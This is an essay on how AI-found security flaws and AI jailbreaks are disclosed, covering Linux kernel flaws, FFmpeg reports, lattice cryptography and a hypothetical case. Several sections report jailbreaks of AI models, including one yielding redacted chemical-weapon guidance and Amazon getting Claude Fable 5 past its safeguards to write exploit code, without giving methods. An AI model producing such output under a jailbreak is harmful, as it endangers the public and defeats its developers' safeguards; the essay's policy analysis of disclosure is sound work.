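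Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH), a member of the kernel security team, defended its silence. Solar Designer, speaking for a closed mailing list where distributions discuss unpublished flaws, had asked the team to warn the list of the most serious flaws about a week before publication. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Greg KH (2026) refused. He wrote that the team could not tell anyone ahead of time without telling everyone, and that legal and government agencies had agreed to no other policy. In a later message, greg k-h (2026) added that the team's role ends once a fix enters the main kernel. His standing advice is to run the latest release, and anyone running it before 29 April already had the fix.

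The kernel developers had also given a public hint, but it was easy to miss. On 25 April they gave Copy Fail a CVSS score of 7.8. By Solar Designer's count, they rated 168 flaws that day, with scores from 7.1 to 9.8. In explaining the Copy Fail score, they listed forged data, a possible way around encryption, and crashes. They did not mention that an ordinary user could get root, although a month earlier the kernel security team had received an exploit that did this. Greg KH said that the people who assign CVE IDs had no way of knowing an exploit was about to appear. James was unconvinced, because a message on a public kernel mailing list had pointed to the real danger on 27 March.

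Theori could have warned the distributions itself. Under the rules of the distributions' list, finders of kernel flaws should go to the kernel team first and write to the list once a fix exists. Flaws reported to the list stay secret for at most 14 days, so a message on 15 April would have given the distributions two weeks to prepare. The kernel team's policy is about twenty years old and well documented, but a finder could easily assume that a security team would tell the distributions about something this serious. Pak and his colleague Andrew Wesie later discussed the disclosure on a podcast. The programme notes, *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026), concede that "mistakes were made and lessons learned".

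The firm also had a tool to sell, and Xint gave the flaw its own website, which advertises the tool and asks visitors whether their software is "AI-era safe." Im's post mentions that the same scan of the cryptography code found other serious flaws, including another way to gain higher privileges, all still going through private disclosure. It also prints the instructions that Lee gave the tool. The post describes none of the other flaws directly, but it still revealed a lot to attackers: that an unfixed flaw existed, what it could do, roughly where to look, and how Theori had searched.

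Attacks followed quickly. On 30 April, UCLA's security office (2026) warned that there were already reports of attacks. On 1 May, according to The Hacker News (2026), CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Neither source gives the number of victims. The timing suggests that most attackers used Theori's post, though they could have worked from the public fix.

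### Dirty Frag

Days later, a similar flaw went through the private channel that Theori had skipped. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, realised that the Copy Fail fix was insufficient. He found two more kernel flaws, now known as Dirty Frag, that together give an attacker root access.

In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), Jeff Kaufman describes how Kim reported the flaws. Kim explained the danger to a closed list of Linux security engineers, who agreed to say nothing for a few days. Meanwhile, the developers fixed the code in public without drawing attention to the fix's importance. This is standard practice for the kernel's networking code, and it relies on outsiders not noticing one change among many. Nine hours after Kim reported one of the flaws, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported it.

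The embargo was due to end on 12 May. The fix for the first flaw appeared in the kernel's public code on 5 May, and Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, publicly noted that it resembled Copy Fail. A researcher who posts as SiCk then read the change, worked out the attack, and published an exploit on 7 May. The participants considered the embargo over, and the full details came out.

Some people assumed that one of the engineers had leaked the secret. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, denied having had any contact with the engineers or knowing the planned date, and apologised to Kim for undermining his work. James (2026), replying in the same thread, thanked SiCk for correcting the record. SiCk said that building an exploit from a public fix is standard practice. Doing so broke no promise, but before publishing a working attack, SiCk could still have asked the maintainers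 whether the distributions had the fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reported that major distributions were hurrying to release updates. The next day, Greg KH (2026) announced in *Dirty Frag* that the first of the two flaws had a CVE ID and a fix. In a message quoted by Schaumann (2026) in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim explained that this fix had accidentally activated another flaw, which stayed open for about nine days. The early end of the embargo did not cause this mistake, because the fix was already public when the embargo ended.

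Kaufman ran a quick test of whether AI models would have recognised the fix as a security patch, and all three models he tried did. When he removed the accompanying text and gave them only the changed code, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as definitely a security patch, ChatGPT 5.5 as probably one, and Claude Opus 4.7 as probably not one. He ran each test once and included no ordinary patches for comparison, so the results don't show how many false alarms the models would raise. An attacker with the resources to check false alarms may not mind them much.

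The Copy Fail fix was public for 28 days before Theori's post, apparently without anyone publishing an exploit. The Dirty Frag fix was public for two days. Part of the difference is probably that people had just learned from Copy Fail what to look for. Even so, giving the distributions two weeks of private notice would be much less useful if outsiders could usually work out the vulnerability from the fix. The notice would work better if the distributions received the patch before it appeared in public code.

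### A report that got no answer

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from the company now called SpaceXAI. He emailed a report to the address the company gives for problems with its models. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers, with the step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon blacked out. He received only an automatic reply.

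He described the episode ten months later, in an August 2026 article written with Gleave. A finder who followed a 90-day deadline could have published in January. The article names the company and the kind of harm but leaves out the method, which is sensible for a jailbreak involving weapons.

Readers can't tell whether SpaceXAI fixed anything. Somebody may have acted on the email without replying, and Barton-Cooper does not report retesting the jailbreak. FAR.AI's later finding that Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak suggests that the company's safeguards were still weak, but not that it had ignored this report. The article documents no misuse of the jailbreak.

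Matthew Green's private report on encrypted reasoning had not led to a fix either, but his blog post let other researchers demonstrate the danger. Barton-Cooper could not take the same approach, because publishing enough detail for others to confirm his jailbreak would have helped people misuse it.

### Claude Fable 5

Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 also described a jailbreak, but the response was much faster. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code that exploited one of them.

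Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called Trump administration officials on Thursday evening to share its report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. An official said the government had already spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

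The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The public record does not establish whether Anthropic or the government heard about Amazon's findings first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon "reportedly" shared them with Anthropic first. Axios gives no date for any notice to Anthropic, and Amazon declined to discuss its contacts with governments. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, says the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the government's action, but does not say who supplied the report or when.

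Anthropic had therefore seen the report by Friday evening, and the government had it by Thursday evening. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. That suggests Anthropic had some chance to respond, but the source may have meant only Friday's conversations. Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most about two days before the calls to officials, unless Amazon had tested the model before its release. By comparison, Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw even when attackers are already using it.

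The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its first statement, Anthropic said that the demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged in its post of 30 June. By then it had found that much weaker models could write the same code.

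In that post, Anthropic also explained why getting past a safeguard is not always dangerous. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. A jailbreak may get through this safety margin without reaching anything an attacker would value, and Anthropic said Amazon's finding was one of these cases. It also said that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

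Officials seem to have judged the jailbreak by what the model behind the safeguards could do. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, it matters little that a weaker model could give the same answer, because the jailbreak might next produce an answer that only Mythos could give. This is a reasonable worry about a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request. But Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

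The government's supporters also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* repeats both claims but notes that the basis for the suspicion is unclear. If the suspicion were correct, the case for acting within hours would be much stronger.

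The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about two and a half weeks after its suspension. This doesn't show which side was right about severity, because by then Anthropic had tested the finding on other models and blocked the technique. The best-documented harm is the loss of access to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The episode also led to a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and a team that monitors Anthropic's main reporting channels around the clock.

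Amazon did not publish its finding. The public learned about it from Anthropic and journalists, so the usual question of whether a blog post appeared too early hardly applies. Amazon took the report to someone other than the model's owner, as a finder might take one to CERT/CC. But CERT/CC cannot order a company to withdraw its product, so going to the government before the owner has had time to respond is a much bigger step.

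### Lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research on a weakness in lattice cryptography that no single owner could repair. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is meant to resist quantum computers, which threaten older kinds of encryption. An internal Claude model produced the results, which appear in four papers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Software has checked the proofs.

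The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger, but faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2^1,024 steps, a 309-digit number, while one quasi-polynomial formula, n^(log₂ n), gives 2^100 steps, a 31-digit number. These figures illustrate the difference in growth and are not estimates of how many steps Anthropic's attack would take. Even 2^100 steps is far too many to be practical, so a major theoretical advance need not break any system in use.

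NIST can revise its standards and cryptographic software makers can change their products, but neither can remove the mathematical weakness. Advance notice would still help, because experts could check which systems the attack affects before users started asking.

At least one group of experts probably had a chance to review Anthropic's findings before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, dated its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* to November 2026. Anthropic published on the last day of that month, so the assessment came out no later than the same day. Assessing such a result from scratch in a few hours would be difficult, but it is unclear how much time the panel had.

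The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards based on lattices. It expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December, the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* said that the agency had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST may have had advance notice, but this is unconfirmed, and it could have started work on 30 November, three days before the statement.

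No documented attack has followed from the papers. Cryptographers can now look for ways to improve the attack and for lattice systems that avoid it. In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster because of other, still unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these were separate from Anthropic's work. Warning users while withholding the details makes sense when an attack may affect existing systems and users already have a safer alternative.

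### The cases side by side

The table shows the state of each fix when the flaw first became public, which for Fable 5 was when news of the government's order came out.

| Case | Finder | Who had notice | What became public, and where | Fix at that time | Documented effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox, March 2026 | Anthropic | Mozilla, from an unstated date | Totals and a few technical details, on Anthropic's site | Most issues fixed | Fixes for hundreds of millions of users |
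| Copy Fail, April 2026 | Theori | Kernel team, 37 days before; no sign of notice to distributions | Full details and an exploit, on the company's blog | In the newest kernels, but not in distributions' older ones | Attacks reported within a day |
| Dirty Frag, May 2026 | Hyunwoo Kim, then Kuan-Ting Chen | Kernel developers and a closed list of security engineers | An outsider's exploit, on GitHub and a personal blog | First flaw fixed in public code; distributions still preparing updates | Distributions rushed out patches |
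| SpaceXAI jailbreak, reported October 2025 | Rich Barton-Cooper | SpaceXAI, ten months before | The jailbreak's existence and the kind of harm, in a newsletter | Unknown | None |
| Encrypted reasoning, May 2026 | Matthew Green | The AI companies, which saw no security implications | The weaknesses, on his blog | None | Later research led to a fix |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon | The government, on 11 June; Anthropic by 12 June, order unknown | An outline of the finding, from Anthropic and the press | None; new classifier by 30 June | All users lost access until 1 July; Anthropic blocked the technique |
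| Lattice cryptography, November 2026 | Anthropic | A panel of cryptographers, probably; NIST unconfirmed | Four papers, from Anthropic | Not applicable; main US standards unbroken | No attacks; experts advised continuing the move to newer encryption |

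## The arguments for and against publishing first

In nearly all of those cases, the owner heard about the flaw before the public did. Some experienced open-source maintainers now think this order matters much less than it used to, because attackers can find the same flaws with the same AI models. Others think it still matters a great deal, especially for small projects.

A company that "publishes first" might send the owner a report an hour or a week after its post goes up. Or it might never contact the owner, who then learns about the flaw from the news or from an attack.

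Never telling the owner is much harder to defend than publishing first. Nearly every argument for early publication depends on somebody then fixing the flaw, and usually only the owner can. Writing to the owner also takes far less work than writing a blog post. The main exception is an owner who may be the attacker, such as the publisher of a backdoored model. Otherwise, people mainly disagree about whether to tell the owner before the public, and how far in advance.

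A report on an open-source project's public bug tracker reaches the maintainers at the same time as everyone else, while a post on a company's own blog reaches them only if one of them happens to read it.

### What publishing first could achieve

People who know about a flaw can switch off the faulty feature or choose another product. Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (January 2007) that secrecy stops people from judging their own risk. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), he added that customers who read about flaws learn to ask for better security. He agreed with a Dutch court that the harm to the chip maker NXP came from selling a faulty chip, not from researchers writing about it.

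Helping users protect themselves is a good reason to publish a warning, but a weaker reason to publish the method. Users need to know which feature to turn off, and rarely need to know how to exploit it. Often there is nothing they can turn off. Even when there is, most users won't see the post. If attackers are slow to find the flaw, immediate publication is safer than a quick private fix only if nearly all users act on it.

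Schneier's main argument for publishing, in 2007, was that companies otherwise put off fixing flaws. A flaw harms a company's customers much more than the company itself, so the company has little reason to pay for a fix until the flaw brings bad publicity. By his account, researchers once reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies began fixing them only when researchers published everything. Bai and Wu (2023), in *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research*, observed that private reports can still face significant delays.

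The best reply comes from Schneier himself, who favored giving the owner a head start because the threat of publication works almost as well as publication, as long as finders really do publish. The argument that publication makes owners hurry therefore supports publishing once a deadline has passed, but not before the owner has had any chance to respond.

A newer argument is that secrecy now protects very little. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that maintainers owed finders a prompt reply and public credit because finders offered two scarce things, knowledge of the flaw and silence until the fix was ready. He argues that neither is worth much now that anyone can run a model about as good as almost any security researcher.

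The Linux kernel's developers reached a similar conclusion from experience. Tom's Hardware quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, several researchers tend to find such a bug at the same time, often on the same day. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to the oss-security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed to several groups that had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo. If one such group is hostile, users come under attack while the maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret.

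Two of Valsorda's points weaken this argument when the finder is an AI company. He concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, and he estimates that open models will catch up in one to three months, which is about as long as a disclosure window. A company that uses an unreleased model to find a flaw therefore probably has a head start on attackers, which it would waste by publishing at once. If it uses a public model, attackers can run the same model that day.

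Valsorda also says that the hard part is now working out which suspected flaws are real, and that attackers probably have the same problem. A company's blog post solves it for them by confirming a flaw. An attacker with 200 suspected flaws and no time to check them may gain more from that one confirmed finding than from another scan.

The Linux evidence may not apply to less popular software, which fewer people search for vulnerabilities. In the same discussion, a finder posting as ROI AI (2026) said it had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is weak evidence because, as Bachmeyer replied, many maintainers no longer answer AI-generated reports they consider invalid.

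Public handling can also bring in more help. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the oss-security discussion in April 2026. Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects were receiving so many reports that handling them all in private led to accidents, which broke embargoes before distributions had enough warning. If the projects made each report public on arrival, a much larger group could work on the fixes. Another reason, according to the kernel's developers, is that many of their automated tests run only on public patches, so a private fix misses those checks and someone has to post it again later.

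Stanley also reported his colleagues' objections. One was that language models are slow and expensive to run, so only people with enough time and money could use them to find a flaw. Stanley had also worried that developers who use AI services to write fixes might reveal secret flaws to those services. His colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to get into the models, which is longer than his projects' 90-day limit on embargoes. For now, Stanley tells his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

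When a project opens a vulnerability report to its own community, the people who see it can often work on the code. A company blog may attract many more readers, but few of them can fix the vulnerability, so publishing there doesn't offer quite the same benefit.

The maintainers who have turned against embargoes also publish much less detail than a typical blog post does. Tarreau (2026), a longtime kernel maintainer, releases his fixes quickly and removes unnecessary details from their descriptions. Under the kernel's rules, AI-found bugs are public, but finders must still send the code that triggers them only to the maintainers. Outsiders can sometimes work out the attack from the fix, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag. Even so, both practices give the public a fix, while a company that publishes first may announce a flaw that nobody has started to fix.

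### What publishing first could cost

Publishing a vulnerability before a fix exists gives attackers a head start. In 2001, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. Schneier (2001) responded to him in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*.

The usual reply is that attackers do their own research and secrets leak. Tarreau goes further and says that embargoes now harm security, because they leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He thinks a determined attacker could find it by running a small model several times. This reply is fairly strong for a flaw that attackers would find within days. Even then, the objection partly holds, because it is better for one attacker to find a flaw than for all of them to read about it.

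The argument against publishing first applies especially to small projects. Lucas Holt, a developer of the small operating system MidnightBSD, argued in a reply to Stanley on the mailing list that just because someone else could use a language model to find a flaw doesn't mean anyone is looking (Holt, 2026). Many researchers scan large, popular projects, but they may never look at a small one until somebody publishes a flaw in it.

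Scanning is getting cheap enough that attackers may soon routinely search small projects for flaws, particularly projects whose code runs inside larger products. But Holt expects only "a few" days, rather than 90, and most finders could allow that even if they expect others to find the flaw within a month.

Owners also need time to test a fix and release it. Holt says he would still have to test a fix written by AI, and that the release process alone takes him a few hours. If a report arrives at noon, a hobbyist with a day job can't start on it until the evening. After that, Linux distributions and other downstream firms have to test the fix themselves.

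Bachmeyer replies that an embargo can also delay the fix, because maintainers have to work in a small group without their usual tools. The kernel's developers deal with this by limiting how long a finished fix stays secret. They prefer to release it immediately, but will wait up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if others need to test it or prepare a large rollout.

Finally, publishing first may damage trust between finders and owners. Red Hat, which sells a business version of Linux, made this argument in October 2026. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (MuyLinux, 2026) explains that experts still have to confirm a finding, judge its real impact, develop a reliable fix and advise the people who run the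 software. Because these experts work for different organisations, they have to trust one another with information that could do harm.

An owner can also break that trust. ROI AI complained that a serious flaw it had reported to OpenStack was "pushed to public", and said it would not have reported the flaw if it had expected this. Making every report public might therefore reduce the number of reports, although the maintainers of an overloaded project might not mind.

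Valsorda thinks finders who have no existing relationship with a project can't help much with sorting real flaws from false ones, so the project loses little by ignoring them. That may be true of a stranger who sends one report, but it is less true of an AI company that expects to send the same maintainers hundreds of reports, because the maintainers will learn whether its reports are reliable.

Red Hat also benefits from the practice it defends, since private notice gives it time to prepare updates for its customers. It was less positive about secrecy in 2015, when Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* argued that the handling of security flaws should become more open, like the rest of open-source development.

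### What a company blog changes

All these arguments apply to individual researchers as well as companies, but a company also has commercial reasons to publish. An impressive finding advertises the model that made it, which can attract customers and investors. If the flaw is in a rival's product, publishing may also hurt the rival.

As a precaution, Google typically lets only Google Project Zero's members and a few Google engineers who work with them see its reports before publication. This makes it harder for the rest of Google to exploit advance knowledge of a competitor's flaws, but Google can still benefit once a flaw is public.

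Critics of these posts also have products to sell. Red Hat complained that Project Glasswing had shared little actionable information "despite its fanfare", and also criticised the disclosure of Copy Fail. The same post discusses a Red Hat support service. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but it shows how common it is for companies to mix security advice with marketing.

The company also chooses how severe the flaw sounds. According to Open Source Security (2026), a software maker benefits from a low severity rating because it can then delay the fix more easily, while a finder who wants prestige hopes for a critical rating. An AI company promoting its model has much the same incentive as that finder.

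A company can limit the problem by publishing other people's ratings too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, about a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, lists Claude's rating as critical and an outside security firm's as medium. The maintainers' rating is blank. A blog post with only Claude's rating would have been accurate but would have made the flaw sound more serious than the outside firm thought.

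Outsiders may not be able to check a company's claims. In 2006, two researchers played a video at a security conference that appeared to show them taking over an Apple laptop in less than a minute. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) recommended an essay that called this "faux disclosure" because it announced a vulnerability without really disclosing it. Such an announcement may attract as much attention as full disclosure but give defenders little they can use. When a company withholds details for safety, outsiders face a similar problem until it publishes them, even if it has posted a hash.

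One argument for company blogs is that readers know who is responsible for the post and can compare it with the company's published policy. In 2018, a flaw affecting several tools for running software in containers became public before some of the affected projects had heard about it. In *Red Hat's disclosure process*, Danen (2018) admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards and said it was looking for improvements. Such an admission is much harder to get from an unknown poster. Bachmeyer suspected that ROI AI, writing from a sales address, was an AI with a product to promote.

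A policy is useful only if the company follows it and outsiders can tell. The company therefore needs to state in its post when it notified the owner, as Theori did in its post on Copy Fail.

A well-read blog can also reach users sooner than an official advisory. CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order* mentions that MITRE has admitted it can't keep up with the volume of CVE reports. But if a flaw has no CVE ID, a blog post may reach many journalists while scanning tools miss the machines that need the patch. Speed is most valuable when users can already act, for example because a fix is out or attacks have started.

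### FFmpeg and Google

A dispute in late 2025 shows how AI-found flaws can burden people who never agreed to deal with them. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and many other products use FFmpeg to play or convert video, but volunteers write almost all of it. In August 2025, Google announced that its AI tool Big Sleep had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including some in FFmpeg. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most of the entries Google later made public had low or medium severity, and the reports came without patches.

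The best-known flaw was in FFmpeg's code for a video format from the game company LucasArts. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* said it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but were annoyed, and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search "people's hobby code" with AI and then expect volunteers to fix it.

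An attacker doesn't need to find somebody who still plays the old game, because a specially made file may be enough to reach the faulty code in any program that includes the old decoder. Google's defenders also argued that FFmpeg is so widely used that its developers have a responsibility to fix security flaws, even if they are volunteers. Jacobs reported in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* that Dan Lorenc of the security firm Chainguard thought publishing vulnerabilities served the public even if it temporarily gave maintainers more work.

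Google had reported the flaws to FFmpeg before publishing the details, so the dispute was not about whether to tell the project first. The early notice, issued under the policy that Willis (2025) had announced in July, named only the product and the deadline. Schneier wanted this kind of publicity for commercial software makers, but FFmpeg has no customers paying for the fix.

The reports did create extra work for FFmpeg. On 8 August 2025, FFmpeg developer Niedermayer counted 57 open FFmpeg issues in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, 17 of them security vulnerabilities (*fuzzer and security issues*, 2025). He said reports were arriving faster, including some from Big Sleep, and that the steady stream of security issues was one reason FFmpeg 8.0 was late.

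If each of the 57 issues took four hours to investigate and fix, a volunteer with ten hours a week would need almost 23 weeks, while a 90-day deadline allows about 13. Not every issue had such a deadline, and several developers could share the work, but new issues would also arrive in the meantime. Some maintainers leave under this kind of pressure. Jacobs cites Nick Wellnhofer, who stepped away from libxml2, a library in nearly every operating system and browser, because of the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

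FFmpeg's main demand was for patches, and in April 2026 it thanked Anthropic for sending some. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes FFmpeg's official account as saying "there are real patches they sent". This suggests that FFmpeg objected more to how Google used AI than to AI-found flaws in general.

A patch may still leave most of the work to the volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, said in an October 2026 talk that each report takes hours to days to assess. According to Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the fix is usually quick once the developers have confirmed a flaw. The kernel's developers, however, say that a tested fix saves them a lot of time even when it is wrong, because it helps them understand the flaw.

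The company that finds the flaws can reduce the burden on maintainers by checking which findings matter before sending them, testing its patches, and paying maintainers for the time they still have to spend. The company gets the publicity, so it seems fair that it should bear more of the burden.

### The exceptions that policies already allow

A company can follow coordinated disclosure and still publish before a fix exists. Between them, the policies of Google's Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI allow this when attackers are using the flaw, the details are already public, the owner doesn't respond or refuses to fix the flaw, or a deadline has passed.

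The Linux kernel's rule on AI-found bugs is broader than any of these exceptions, but the kernel's developers chose it for their own software. A company can't assume that another project would agree to it.

None of these exceptions gives a company a good reason not to contact the owner. A company can't cite an expired deadline or an unresponsive owner if it never sent a report. When details leak or attacks begin, the owner needs the report even more urgently.

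Some cases are less clear. Valsorda mentions that curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month in 2026. A finder who got no answer that month could hardly call curl negligent, since it had announced the break. If the flaw could wait, the finder could reasonably hold the report until the break ended. If attackers were using the flaw, the finder could ask a coordinator for help reaching the developers.

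### Questions for judging a post

The arguments and exceptions suggest six questions for anyone judging a company's post about a flaw:

1. Who could fix the flaw or protect users, and when did each of them hear about it?
2. What can readers do to protect themselves today because of the post?
3. How much work does the post save an attacker?
4. If the company published early, which exception applied, and what is the evidence?
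5. Who gains from the timing and wording, and can outsiders check the claims?
6. Who has to do the work that the post creates, and how has the company helped?

In a hypothetical case, an AI company called Northfield has an unreleased model that finds a flaw in Pagebox, an open-source program that lets website visitors upload documents. Two volunteers maintain Pagebox, and one of Northfield's rivals uses it in a popular chatbot.

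On Monday, Northfield emails the maintainers a full report and a draft patch. On Thursday, having received no reply, it publishes a blog post titled "Our model found a critical hole in a leading chatbot". The post names Pagebox and says the flaw is in the code for unpacking compressed files. It advises websites to stop accepting such files, includes a video of the attack but no working code, and warns that attackers "may already know" about the flaw.

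The maintainers had three days' notice, but the rival had none. The rival could have stopped its chatbot from accepting compressed files within hours, so a private warning on Monday would have protected many people without revealing anything to attackers. The best thing about the post is that it gives other websites a precaution they can take immediately. But those websites can follow the advice without knowing which part of the code is faulty, and an attacker would learn from the advice alone that compressed files are worth investigating.

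Northfield probably had a head start on attackers because its model is unreleased. It loses much of that lead by publishing a post that confirms the flaw is real and shows where to look. The claim that attackers "may already know" is true of almost any flaw, so it doesn't justify an exception. Waiting three days without a reply doesn't justify one either, especially when the recipients are volunteers who may have been at work.

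The title names the rival's type of product rather than Pagebox, which has the flaw. This suggests Northfield was thinking about its competitor. "Critical" is Northfield's own rating, and readers can't verify the video. The draft patch helps, but two volunteers now have to test it during a working week while attackers study the same code.

Suppose that on Tuesday two of Northfield's customers found evidence that somebody had used the flaw to break into their websites. Attackers would already have the method, so a public warning on Wednesday could protect people with much less harm. Northfield would still need to tell the maintainers and the rival about the attacks first, even if only by a few hours. It would also have no reason to mention the chatbot in the title.
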